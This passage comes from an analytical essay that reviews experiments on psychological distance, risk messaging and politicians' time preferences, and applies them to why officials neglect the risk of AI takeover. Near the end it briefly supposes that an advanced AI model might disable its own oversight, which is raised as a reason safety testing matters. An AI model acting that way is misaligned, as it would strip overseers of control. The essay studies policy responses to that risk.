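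Seventy-eight labs in 27 countries and regions collected usable data from 11,775 people. The software assigned each person to one of four experiments and to a near or a distant version of it. The time and space experiments closely followed the originals, except that each lab used its own cities. In Gothenburg, for example, the new home was just outside either the city or Kiruna, over 1,200 km away. The team found no suitable originals for the other two kinds of distance, so they adapted the same design. For likelihood, participants imagined helping a friend move home if the friend got a new job, which had either a 95% or a 5% chance. For social distance, they imagined the activities being done by a person much like themselves or by someone of a different age, gender, education and interests.

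The theory predicts a positive d in all four experiments.

| Kind of distance | People | Average number of abstract answers, near version | Average number of abstract answers, distant version | d (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2,941 | 9.09 of 19 | 9.41 of 19 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Space | 2,973 | 8.31 of 13 | 8.41 of 13 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Likelihood | 2,936 | 4.53 of 9 | 4.62 of 9 | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |
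| Social | 2,926 | 10.60 of 25 | 9.28 of 25 | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |

Moving an activity from tomorrow to next year changed, on average, about a third of one answer out of 19. The effect is less than a tenth of the size Liberman and Trope found. With a d of 0.08, a randomly chosen person thinking about next year would have a more abstract score than one thinking about tomorrow about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if distance had no effect. The intervals for the effects of spatial distance and likelihood include zero.

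Social distance had the opposite of the predicted effect, with participants choosing more abstract descriptions for the person who resembled them. They apparently did so because people tend to find the abstract descriptions on the questionnaire more flattering than the concrete ones. "Securing the house", for example, sounds more purposeful than "putting a key in the lock". When Calderon and colleagues controlled for how flattering the descriptions were, the effect disappeared (d = 0.006).

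In the time experiment, the same correction raised d slightly, from 0.08 to 0.12, with a confidence interval clearly above zero, so distance in time may have some of the effect the theory predicts. But of the 19 activities in the questionnaire, five showed a clear effect in the predicted direction and five showed a clear effect in the opposite direction. This is odd because the theory treats the effect as a general habit of mind.

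The small effects are unlikely to be due to a lack of data, because each experiment had a better than 99.9% chance of detecting an effect as small as d = 0.2. The earlier studies had almost no chance of detecting effects as small as the ones these experiments found. Their median power for the time effect was about 5%, and a new experiment would need nearly 5,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

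### The defenders' reply

The theory's defenders replied in the same journal with *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They argue that the project fell short of the usual standards of psychological research in several ways, and that considerable other evidence supports the effect, including recent high-powered, preregistered studies. They also argue that it makes sense for people to rely on high-level features when thinking about distant things, because those features change less over distance than details do. That is a good reason to expect the effect, but it can't show that distance changes how people think about an action such as locking a door.

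One of their objections is that many participants were not paying attention. Calderon and colleagues had asked people afterwards to recall the situation they had imagined, and 17.4% got it wrong. In the time experiment, 21.5% could not say whether they had been thinking about tomorrow or next year. This is a real weakness, but when Calderon and colleagues removed those people, the estimate for time stayed at 0.08, although the confidence interval now just included zero. Some of the remaining participants may have been careless too, but carelessness would have to account for the loss of more than nine-tenths of the original effect, and removing the most obvious cases should have brought some of it back.

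The defenders also object that some participants answered in a language that was not their first, and that some translations lost the intention of the original wording. Independent translators had checked each version by translating it back into English, which catches plain errors but can miss a change of tone. If language were the main problem, results should have varied between the 15 languages, but Calderon and colleagues found no sign that they did. The test was not very sensitive, because labs averaged fewer than 40 people per experiment. Still, results varied between labs no more than chance would produce, which makes it hard to believe that a strong effect appeared wherever the materials were good.

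The defenders also say the ways of creating distance were confusing, weak or mixed up with positive and negative wording. They are right about the wording in the social experiment, a problem the original paper also reports. Weakness is a less convincing explanation for the result of the time experiment, which used the same contrast between tomorrow and next year that had apparently produced a d of 0.92 with 32 people.

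Their related objection is that the project did not check the manipulations people had actually received. Each participant rated how distant something felt in an experiment other than their own, so that memory and earlier responses would not affect the answer. These ratings differed strongly, with a d of 0.98 for time and 1.98 for likelihood. They show that "next year" feels further away than "tomorrow" when people are asked directly, but not that the distance stayed in people's minds while they answered 19 questions about brushing teeth and paying rent. The objection therefore has some merit, but it applies equally to the original experiments, which relied on the same kind of instruction.

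The defenders also reanalysed some of the project's data and ran a new replication, and both showed an effect of distance in time. Calderon and colleagues found a small effect themselves, so the disagreement is about size. A statistically significant effect could still be too small to matter to a minister. The usual explanation of official neglect requires distance to change how people think by more than a fraction of one answer out of 19.

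Calderon and colleagues also accept a criticism of the measure. The questionnaire captures whether people think about why or how they do something, but construal-level theory also covers other kinds of abstraction, such as sorting things into broader categories, which distance might affect more. Calderon and colleagues mention work by Nguyen and colleagues (2023) suggesting that a revised version of the questionnaire may show larger and more reliable effects of time. The evidence on broader categories is not encouraging, though, because a 2020 replication by Calderon and three co-authors did not support work by Wakslak and colleagues on how people think about improbable events. That weakens half of the supposed loop in which improbable events seem abstract and abstract events seem improbable.

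A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also raises points about design and measurement but argues against treating the results as a simple success or failure for the theory. It proposes making the evidence easier to find, combine and reuse, so that psychologists can revise the theory as results come in. This would help if the revisions specified in advance when distance should matter and by how much. Without such limits, defenders could attribute any failed replication to some feature of the experiment, and nobody could use the theory to predict how an official would respond to a briefing.

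### Abstraction without distance

On this evidence, the link between distance and abstract thinking is at best weak, and it is unproven for spatial distance, social distance and likelihood. Officials may still picture an AI takeover abstractly, because there is no precedent to supply the details. If so, they need a fuller account of how a takeover might unfold, which an earlier predicted date would not provide.

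If going from next year to tomorrow changes only a third of an answer in 19, a shorter capability timeline, such as three years instead of ten, would probably do little to make an official's picture of a takeover more concrete. The experiments do not rule out a larger effect, because most of them compared dates no more than a year apart. Soderberg and colleagues found larger effects when the two dates were further apart and when the nearer date was further off, which might suggest larger effects over many years. But the pattern for the nearer date was no longer significant once they removed three studies, and both patterns come from published results that Maier and colleagues think are biased.

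These participants also differ greatly from ministers. Their median age was 20, more than two-thirds were women, and 52 of the labs offered only course credit for taking part. They imagined everyday actions that carried no risk to anyone. Officials might think either more or less abstractly about distant events than students do, since many plan for future years as part of their job. Calderon and colleagues found little difference between countries, which makes a large difference between students and officials somewhat less likely. However, students in different countries may have more in common with each other than with ministers.

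Calderon and colleagues did not test whether distance changes judgments or choices. Soderberg and colleagues had found a medium effect on these as well, across 182 studies, and the experiments in which students picked coursework or bid for gambles are of this type. Calderon and colleagues ask how a near-zero effect on abstraction could produce such large effects on behaviour. Distance might influence choices in some other way, in which case the theory's predictions could be right even though its explanation is wrong. The results on choices might also reflect the same publication bias.

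The few larger tests on judgments give some support to the second possibility. Randy McCarthy, Heider, Scherer and colleagues repeated at eight sites an experiment in which distance had made people's opinions of "warm" and "cold" individuals differ more. They found an effect of d = 0.10, which was not significantly different from zero. Years before the multi-lab project, Trope and Liberman themselves acknowledged the lack of consistent effects of distance in time on moral judgment in their 2014 paper with Eyal, *Thinking of why a transgression occurred may draw attention to extenuating circumstances*.

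Experiments that put people directly into an abstract or concrete frame of mind do not depend on distance to produce the abstraction. Lermer and colleagues found that thinking concretely about a danger made it seem more likely, and this might hold even if the danger's date does not affect how people picture it. In that case, how a minister's briefing describes the danger would matter more than the year it gives.

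Discounting does not depend on whether distance makes thinking abstract, so even if claim 1 is false, officials can still put off acting on an AI takeover because it would happen later. The explanation then has to rest on how officials value later outcomes and on what voters will reward.

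## Experiments that make distant risks feel closer

Even if distance does not make people think abstractly, they might still support stronger action against a risk that feels close than against one that feels remote. Researchers tested this on climate change before they tested it on AI, and found that closeness alone does very little to increase support.

### Climate change

People who feel that climate change is close tend to do more about it. *Does psychological distance to climate change affect climate action?* (Langlais, Mauduy and colleagues, 2026) combined 40 studies with 36,305 participants and found a correlation of −0.24 between distance and action, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. It also combined 34 experiments, with 57,855 participants, in which researchers had tried to make climate change feel closer. The effect on action in those experiments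 was small, with a correlation of only 0.03, or a d of about 0.06.

The gap between the two results suggests that feeling distant is more a symptom of not caring than a cause of it. People who already worry about the climate read about it, notice local floods and come to feel that it is near. A message that only makes the problem seem near doesn't supply the worry that came first. Most of the messages may also have been too weak, since a paragraph of text may not change a feeling built up over years. Langlais and colleagues found somewhat larger effects when researchers targeted several kinds of distance at once. Their exploratory analyses suggest that the correlation could exceed 0.10 under the best conditions, but that figure is for what people intend to do in their own lives.

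Participants may also have felt little distance to begin with. *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reports that in opinion polls, most people already think climate change is happening now and close by. UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023) adds that in 1997, almost half of American respondents already believed it had begun. In some studies, people who thought of climate change as harming faraway places were more willing to support action.

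This is a reason to be careful about applying the climate results to AI takeover, which feels much more distant to begin with, so a message has more room to make it feel closer. But if a lack of room were the main problem, the older climate experiments should have worked better than the recent ones. Langlais and colleagues found that the year of data collection did not explain the differences between studies.

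*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports more mixed results from a test of 11 short exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries, with a control group that read a literary passage. The exercise meant to reduce psychological distance raised belief in climate change the most, by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Average belief was already about 86, which left little room for gains, and the exercise also worked on people who started below 35. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised support for policies such as higher carbon taxes the most, by 2.6 points.

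Participants could also get real trees planted by doing the dull task of picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Those who had done the distance exercise appeared to plant fewer trees than the control group, perhaps partly because the exercise was long and used up the time they had set aside for the survey. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five of the 11 exercises increased tree planting, but the distance exercise was not among them.

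*Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging* treats the same experiment as support for reducing distance, because writing a letter to a future generation reduces social distance. That is a fair description, but writing the letter also makes people think about what they owe to someone and how they will look to that person later. Even if reduced distance explains the result, the gain in policy support is under three points in a hundred.

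Construal-level theory doesn't predict a simple gain from making a risk feel closer. *“Proximising” climate change reconsidered* found that a near view makes people rely more on fear, but the evidence is mixed. The effect appeared when the researchers measured self-reported fear but not when they induced fear, and people who report more fear may differ from others in many ways. If the result holds, presenting an AI takeover as closer in time would most affect officials who already fear one and so need the least persuading.

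A message can also fail because it doesn't make the risk feel closer. *Whose house is on fire* reports that messages presenting climate change as close in time or as affecting people like the audience have inconsistent effects on how distant it feels. So when an experiment finds no effect on support, it matters whether the message changed how distant the risk felt.

### A date for transformative AI

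The most direct test of claim 5 on members of the public was about job losses rather than AI takeover. Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, surveyed 2,440 US adults and told each of three randomly chosen groups that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by one date: 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group got no date. The survey took place in March 2024, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), so the earliest date was less than three years away. Participants read that experts expected machine learning and robotics to take over many kinds of work, including programming, legal administration, teaching and nursing.

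Earlier forecast dates generally did not make people more concerned about job loss or increase their support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three forecast groups, they found that reading any forecast raised concern about unemployment caused by technology but did not change policy preferences.

The study was large enough to rule out a big effect. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. That gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between two groups, but the study could have missed a smaller difference.

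Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, which is the opposite of what the psychological explanation predicts. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. The result could be a fluke, because one group can differ significantly from the control group without differing significantly from the other two forecast groups. But if they are right, an earlier date made the event feel both closer in time and less likely. Trope and Liberman expect the dimensions of psychological distance to move together, but a surprising forecast may move them in opposite directions. A minister who hears that a takeover could come in three years may conclude that the forecaster is not serious.

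Participants also estimated when automation would reach their own jobs and other people's, and the forecasts hardly changed those estimates. Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". The experiment is therefore limited as evidence on claim 5, since it tells us little about what people would support if they came to believe in a short timeline. AI systems have become far more capable since March 2024, and more readers would probably find a similar forecast plausible today.

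A forecast of takeover could also affect policy views differently from a forecast of job loss. Many Americans probably had a view of basic income or retraining before they heard of transformative AI, and a new date for its arrival gives them little reason to revise it. Fewer people have a settled view on testing advanced models for signs that they resist oversight. But job loss is more familiar, so a forecast of it should have been easier to take personally than one of takeover.

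### Writing oneself into the disaster

In the As-If Machine experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues, each participant filled in a form about their life, and an AI system used the answers to write the opening of a story in which something went wrong. The participant then continued the story for six or seven minutes, while the system suggested a few words whenever they paused. In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, the participant in the story needed a specialist and faced a 14-month wait because the government had cut the grants that train specialists. In the second, with 894 people, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted the participant's day.

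Each experiment had two comparison groups. One read a story written by experts, either about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy or about ordinary life after a satellite attack. The other used the same co-writing system to write an unrelated story, such as one about meeting a celebrity. The table shows the advantage of co-writing about the risk over each alternative, in standard deviations.

| Compared with | Science funding: closeness | Science funding: attitudes | Satellites: closeness | Satellites: attitudes |
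|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an expert's story | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Co-writing an unrelated story | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Subtracting the first row from the second gives a rough estimate of what the experts' stories did by themselves. They made the risk feel closer by about 0.44 standard deviations for science funding and 0.52 for satellites, and changed attitudes by about −0.06 and 0.13, respectively. So an ordinary written story, which is roughly what a good briefing paper or newspaper feature can offer, made the risk feel a good deal closer but barely changed what people supported.

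Co-writing about the satellite attack changed attitudes, including how much people wanted to spend and whether they said they would vote against a candidate who cut the funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. In both experiments, they estimated that a substantial part of the effect came from the attack feeling closer.

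That analysis cannot establish cause, as the researchers acknowledge. They randomly assigned people to a writing task but not to a level of closeness, and they measured closeness and attitudes together after the task. Someone who already cared about satellites might have found the story more relevant and also favoured more spending. The story may also have taught people how much of daily life depends on satellites, especially paying by card, which many participants wrote afterwards that they hadn't realised. Learning that could make the risk feel closer and separately make the spending look more worthwhile.

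The science-funding results are another reason for doubt. The analysis estimates that closeness raised support by 0.33 standard deviations compared with unrelated writing, but overall support rose by only 0.10. If both figures are right, something else about the task lowered support by about 0.23. This is possible, since some participants said they became absorbed in their own predicament and lost sight of funding as a policy issue. A simpler explanation is that the analysis overstates the role of closeness.

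Ashkinaze and colleagues also calculated how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to explain away the result. It would have to produce a correlation between the unexplained parts of closeness and attitudes of about 0.40 for science funding and at least 0.56 for satellites. A weak hidden influence could not do this, but the calculation cannot show whether a strong one exists.

The results probably differed between the two topics because people's opinions on science funding were more settled. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as satellite security in the preceding two years, and political ideology explained more of people's views on it. Compared with the expert's story, co-writing raised support by 0.32 standard deviations among people who knew little about science funding, but it had almost no effect among those who knew more. Ashkinaze and colleagues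 did not vary how settled opinions were, so other differences between the experiments could be responsible.

If they are right, personal stories about AI takeover should work best on people who have hardly thought about it, which in 2024 might have included many legislators. A minister responsible for AI has by now heard the arguments several times, often from people with an interest in the outcome, and is more likely to resemble the participants who already knew about science funding.

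Detail could also put people off. In the science-funding story, the 14-month wait was the second most common subject of both praise and complaints. Of the 78 substantive complaints about the satellite story, 29 concerned plausibility, and one person called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". A story about AI takeover would face a stronger version of this objection, because readers cannot check its details against anything that has happened. Participants answered right after writing, so it is unknown whether any of the change lasted until the next day, let alone until a vote.

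### Extinction headlines and a nerve agent

Some critics worry that extinction warnings work too well, drawing attention away from bias, misinformation and other harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that style would not affect the results. Participants saw five headlines about catastrophe, five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none.

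Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the second experiment, people who read these headlines also rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for testing many hypotheses. In the third and largest experiment, that rating rose by 0.11, which was not statistically significant. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence that the headlines distract people from present harms, which seems right, though the second experiment leaves some room for doubt.

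The finding is about individuals, who can worry about one risk without worrying less about another. A ministry has a fixed number of staff and a parliament a fixed number of sitting days, so extinction warnings could still divert staff and time from present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi found that people thought AI was less able to cause a catastrophe than to cause present harms, and less likely to, but rated the impact of the two as roughly equal. So the catastrophe seemed remote mainly because it seemed improbable. Timing may also have played a part, because the question about likelihood covered only the next ten years, and even someone sure that a catastrophe would come in fifteen years should have given it a low score.

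A risk can be made vivid without mentioning when it might occur. In an experiment led by Tabi Ward and described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one short story about an AI risk. The risks included biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that gave statistics on the scale of the problem. Every story raised concern, and those about one victim raised it slightly more, by 0.06 on the study's measure. The researchers attribute the difference to vividness, but people rated the vividness themselves, so this explanation has the same weakness as the one about closeness in the As-If Machine experiments.

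The most compelling story in Ward's experiment, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was also the only one set in a hypothetical future rather than taken from a news report. Nerve agents are frightening whoever designs them, so the topics aren't cleanly comparable. Still, a hypothetical event told through a named victim's story was more compelling than several real events. This fits the earlier suspicion that officials picture a takeover vaguely because nobody has described one to them in detail.

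A takeover is harder to write about in this way because it would harm billions of people at once, and a story about one of them leaves out the scale, which is the main reason to fear a takeover. The nerve agent also fits a familiar story, in which someone dies from a weapon another person made.

### The case for dropping extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to lead with concrete harms instead of extinction. They argue that politicians will take on the technology industry only when voters care a great deal about AI, but voters rank it low among their concerns. Years of prominent extinction warnings have not changed that. People do respond to threats to jobs and children, and laws addressing those threats could introduce safeguards, such as compulsory testing before release and independent audits, that would also help against a catastrophe.

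Their main evidence is a message test they ran in the United States in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages drawn at random from a set of 18. Respondents picked the message most likely to make them act and the one least likely to, with action meaning something like signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best on average, and those about children did well whatever the wording. Extinction ranked last of six themes overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

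This method ranks messages against one another, so some theme has to come last. Without a control group, it cannot show whether the extinction messages persuaded people slightly, had no effect or put them off. Hoes and Gilardi used a control group and found that extinction headlines made people take the danger more seriously. If such headlines also leave concern about present harms largely intact, campaigners have less reason to drop them than the ranking suggests, although time spent talking about jobs may still achieve more.

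Respondents were also predicting what they would do. The tree-planting results suggest caution about such predictions, because an exercise that strengthened belief in climate change did not improve the one outcome that took effort. Trippenbach and colleagues have some evidence of behaviour from internet searches. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the major summits and statements about extinction, then rose in August 2025 after news reports about the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. This is suggestive, but it is one episode, and the researchers describe search data as volatile.

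Jobs may be a weaker theme than they seem. Menon and Zhang told people that AI would take jobs within about two years, which is about as concrete and immediate as such a warning can be, but support for policies did not rise. One possible reason is that a harm can be so personal that people stop seeing it as the government's problem. In Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but seldom connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Some of the As-If Machine's writers likewise became so occupied with their own medical appointment that they forgot about the funding.

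It is also unclear whether the extinction messages failed because of distance. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better, though they also concerned a possible future disaster. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss a similar case, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that they credit with affecting public opinion and policy. They say it succeeded because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. If that is right, the problem with takeover messages is the lack of a precedent rather than the distance of the event.

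The last step of Trippenbach and colleagues' argument is the hardest to test, because it depends on what legislators write into law once the public is angry. The researchers compare this step to environmental policy, where separate concerns about air quality, biodiversity and energy security grew into a single agenda, but they do not claim that AI will follow the same course. They accept that a campaign about chatbots and children could produce only parental controls. Even a law that required testing might help less than they hope, since testing whether a chatbot encourages self-harm does not show whether the model would disable its own oversight.

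## Studies of how politicians trade the present against the future

Nearly all participants in the experiments so far were members of the public, and politicians might respond differently. A few research teams have asked politicians to choose between sooner and later benefits, and the results don't fit the usual picture of short-sighted officials very well. In one comparison, politicians were about as patient as citizens. In another study, how soon politicians faced an election had no detectable effect on their choices, and their beliefs about voters predicted those choices better.

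### A community centre in six months or two years

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave the same decision tasks to sitting members of parliament and citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel. In one task, participants chose between a community centre built in six months with a guaranteed $10 million and one that would get more money after two years. The later sum rose in steps from $11 million to $25 million, and the researchers recorded the first sum for which each person chose to wait, with a lower sum indicating more patience.

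The figures in the paper's appendix, *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, are less dramatic than its abstract, which calls politicians' time preferences "distinct" and so might suggest that they were less patient. The table gives the average sum, in millions of dollars, for which people first chose to wait, with the number of people in brackets.

| Country | Politicians | Citizens |
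|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 14.03 (130) | 14.03 (899) |
| Canada | 13.81 (52) | 14.85 (231) |
| Israel | 16.64 (29) | 15.80 (408) |
| All three | 14.31 (211) | 14.63 (1,538) |

Politicians were somewhat more patient than citizens in Canada, somewhat less patient in Israel, and no different in Belgium. The confidence intervals for politicians and citizens overlap in all three countries, and the 29 Israeli politicians are too few to support much of a conclusion. Israeli and Belgian citizens differed from each other more than politicians differed from citizens in any of the three countries. The averages exclude people who gave inconsistent answers, about 30% of the politicians and half of the citizens.

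On average, politicians wanted about 43% more money to wait another 18 months, or roughly 27% a year, compared with about 29% a year for citizens. Both rates are far higher than the 5% or so a year implied by the δ of 0.95 in the earlier worked example. But they may not reflect impatience alone, since a $14 million community centre may not be 40% more useful than a $10 million one, and some participants may have doubted that the later money would arrive. The task also provides little evidence about present bias, because even the earlier centre was six months away. If "now" lasts only a day or so, both options lie in the future and β cancels out.

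Politicians did no better than citizens on the other tasks. In one, 84% of politicians and 71% of citizens voted to spend another $100 million on a government loan programme that had paid back less than the state had put in. Political experience evidently doesn't prevent common errors of judgment. The results of experiments on the public are therefore a reasonable first guess about politicians, at least until someone repeats those experiments with politicians.

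### Choosing for someone else

Politicians might discount later benefits themselves and still disapprove of impatience in others. In *Politicians' Social Welfare Criteria*, Ambuehl, Blesse and colleagues (2023) had German federal and state legislators decide which payment options to leave open to another person. Each legislator might be paired with a real citizen, who would then choose from those options. One menu had three options: €24 in six months; €3 now and €15 in six months; or €6 now and €3 in six months. The legislators also edited a similar menu in which the earliest payment came after a month.

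More than half the legislators removed the least patient option. Those who removed options expected that nearly a quarter of citizens would otherwise have chosen one of them, so they did treat impatience as something to correct. But they removed options about equally often whether or not a menu included immediate money. Of those who gave valid answers for both menus, 61% intervened both times and 6% intervened just once.

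Economists often treat the pull of immediate rewards as a possible mistake that policy may correct, and steady discounting as a preference to respect. The legislators did not distinguish between the two.

Removing the least patient option was a mild intervention, since taking it meant giving up most of the money. Even a person with the β of 0.7 from the earlier example would choose the €24. The sample was also small. Ambuehl and colleagues invited 2,588 legislators, but only 423 responded, and fewer than 200 of those gave valid answers to this part. Still, the results make it harder to argue that politicians neglect later harms because they see nothing wrong with impatience. However, the legislators were deciding anonymously for one stranger, so voters would not learn what they chose.

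### A ten-year repair or a sixty-year bridge

In *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023) surveyed more than 1,500 local politicians in Canada over three years. They asked the politicians to imagine a choice that would annoy a great many voters, between two plans for a major bridge in very poor repair. Plan A was emergency repairs that would keep the bridge going for ten years. Plan B was a new, higher-capacity bridge that would take five years to build and last at least 60. Work had to begin immediately under either plan, so nobody could put off the decision.

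In 2020, the description of Plan B mentioned re-routed traffic and longer commutes. For 2021 and 2022, the researchers made the disruption worse by saying that the council would demolish the old bridge and send drivers over a more distant one, with serious congestion and "considerable frustration for residents".

Most politicians chose the new bridge in all three years, but the share was about 12 percentage points lower with the more painful description. Among politicians who answered both versions, the drop was 11 points. Some of the drop may reflect a change of mood after 2020, since the two versions ran in different years. The revision also made the repair plan more attractive by shortening the work from four months to ten weeks and promising little effect on traffic, so the drop doesn't measure only the effect of making the new bridge sound more painful.

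Neither version in the Canadian survey mentioned money, although a new bridge would cost far more than a patched one. In *Do voters' biases impede future‐oriented policy‐making?*, Cronert and Nyman (2023) surveyed 3,925 Swedish local councillors, partly through experiments about environmentally friendly public investments. Councillors were less supportive when paying for an investment meant an outright loss, such as a tax rise or a cut elsewhere, than when it meant forgoing a gain, such as by using up a surplus. If the Canadian survey had included a tax rise, the new bridge would probably have been less popular. Some politicians may also have chosen the new bridge for its size rather than its durability.

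Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with politicians caring only about the next election. Most Canadian municipalities hold elections every four years and the new bridge takes five years to build, so Plan B brings disruption before the next election and a finished bridge only after it. A politician who ignored everything after that election would have little reason to choose Plan B.

### Impatient voters, in politicians' eyes

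In 2022 the researchers also asked the Canadian politicians to place voters on a scale from 0 (impatient and focused on the short term) to 10 (able to ignore short-term distractions and focus on the long term). Of the politicians, 48% placed voters on the short-term side, 35% on the long-term side and 17% at the midpoint.

Politicians who thought voters were focused on the short term were 16 percentage points less likely to choose the new bridge, a larger difference than the one associated with the extra disruption. The 16 points appear to compare the two ends of the scale, so the gap would be smaller between politicians whose views of voters differed less. In the simplest of the study's models, about 52% of politicians at the short-term end would still choose the new bridge in its more disruptive version, compared with 68% at the long-term end.

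Sheffer and colleagues also argue that politicians who see voters as short-sighted react more strongly to short-term costs. The more painful description lowered support for the new bridge by 13 points among these politicians and by 8 points among those who saw voters as long-sighted. Their argument is plausible, but the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant.

It is also unclear whether the belief causes the choice. A councillor who wants a new bridge may like to think that voters want one too. The link remained after the researchers controlled for the same politicians' choices in earlier years and how important they thought roads and bridges were, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Researchers could test this better by changing the belief, for example by showing some councillors evidence that voters elsewhere had rewarded a long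 and disruptive project, and then checking whether they chose differently.

Politicians in other countries also tend to doubt voters' patience. Between March 2022 and March 2023, interviewers put the same question to 982 national and regional politicians in 11 countries, including Australia, Germany, Israel and Sweden. Surveys of more than 12,000 citizens in those countries provided a comparison. Opinions varied widely in both groups, but on average politicians placed voters more than a point closer to the short-term end of the scale than citizens did. The gap was similar from country to country, even though the countries elect their parliaments in very different ways.

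Politicians were no more likely than citizens to call voters ignorant, but they were more likely to think that voters blame governments for things outside their control and that voters care about a single issue. A politician who believes this has little reason to spend money on preventing a harm several years away, because they would expect voters to blame the government if the harm happened anyway and to pay no attention if it was prevented.

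Politicians meet more voters than most people do, so they may be right about them, and citizens may have overstated their concern for the future. Election results can show how voters actually behave. In Finland, people vote for a named person on a party's list, which makes it possible to compare individual candidates. *Does it pay to think about the future?* (Lindholm, Rapeli and von Schoultz, 2023) compared candidates' votes in the 2019 parliamentary election with their willingness to invest in the future at some cost to present wellbeing. The more future-oriented candidates tended to be younger, more left-wing and more socially liberal. They neither gained nor lost a significant number of votes for being future-oriented.

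So some politicians may wrongly fear that voters will punish them for thinking long-term. But only 31% of the candidates answered the survey, and voters may not have known what their candidate thought about the distant future. Holding a far-sighted opinion also provokes voters much less than closing the bridge they take to work.

### Why the election date made no difference

Canadian provinces hold municipal elections in different years. Nova Scotia voted in 2020, Alberta and Quebec in 2021, and British Columbia and Ontario in 2022. In any year of the bridge survey, therefore, some politicians were close to an election while others were years away from one. Many also answered the survey more than once as their own election approached.

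If elections make politicians short-sighted, support for the new bridge should have fallen as polling day approached. In a simple comparison, support fell by about two points for each year closer to the election. This pattern disappeared when Sheffer and colleagues accounted for characteristics such as age and education, or compared each politician with the same politician in another year. Politicians in an election year also did not differ significantly from the rest.

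The researchers offer several explanations. Canadian local politicians usually win re-election, so they may not worry much about the next vote. They may think that voters will put up with traffic for the sake of a good bridge, or that voters won't think about the bridge at all when they vote. Elections might matter more for decisions about taxes and cash benefits. The effect might also appear only in the last months or weeks of a campaign, which measuring time in years could miss.

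The Canadian survey is also limited because the new bridge always opened after the next election, whether that election was three months or three years away. In the earlier worked example, the election mattered because some benefits came before it and others after. The survey therefore tests whether politicians grow more short-sighted as a vote approaches, but not whether they would favour a project more if it could be finished in time for them to take the credit. Comparing a bridge that opens in three years with one that opens in five, for politicians four years from an election, would come closer to testing that.

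According to the bridge study, only one earlier experiment had tested how a coming election affects politicians' discounting, and the effect was small. In the community-centre task, politicians reminded of an election required $14.65 million to wait, compared with $14 million without the reminder. This made them slightly less patient, but the difference was not statistically significant. The reminder appeared to affect politicians with safe seats more than those who might lose, whereas one would expect the opposite if safe seats explained the Canadian result. That difference could easily be chance too.

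Sheffer and Loewen (2019), in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, found that reminding 440 American local politicians of their accountability to voters made them take more risks, but only if they wanted to run again. So the lack of an effect on the bridge decision can't simply mean that local politicians never think about re-election.

Most of the Swedish councillors Cronert and Nyman surveyed thought that electoral competition encourages rather than discourages investment. Only a small minority of those in governing coalitions seemed prepared to let a close election change their decisions. Cronert and Nyman point out that voters can see a park or a bridge being built, and that construction can bring local jobs. A government that expects to lose may also invest to limit its successor's choices. All this weakens the assumption that long-term projects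 win votes only once they are complete. A testing regime for advanced AI gives voters less to see while it is being set up, though a minister can still open an institute as a visible step.

### Beliefs about voters and the AI forecast

In the worked example of official neglect, the official gave half weight to anything that happened after the election. The Canadian results suggest that this weight depends less on the date than on what a politician thinks voters notice and reward. Two councillors with the same election date could give very different weight to the future if one expects credit for a sensible investment long before it pays off and the other expects only complaints about the traffic.

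If that is right, giving the second councillor a longer term would not help much, because they would still expect voters to be impatient at the end of it. Showing the councillor good evidence that voters are more patient than that might help more, but this is a guess, because none of these studies tried to change politicians' beliefs about voters.

A minister who privately accepts a forecast that AI systems capable of a takeover will exist in three years has a personal reason to act, but has a political reason only if voters also believe the forecast or would at least give credit for acting on it. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, Americans who read that AI would soon cause job losses hardly changed their policy views. A minister who knows of such results might conclude, perhaps correctly, that acting early would win few votes. The less patient the minister thinks voters are, the stronger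 the political case for putting the deepfake law first.

### How far a bridge resembles an AI takeover

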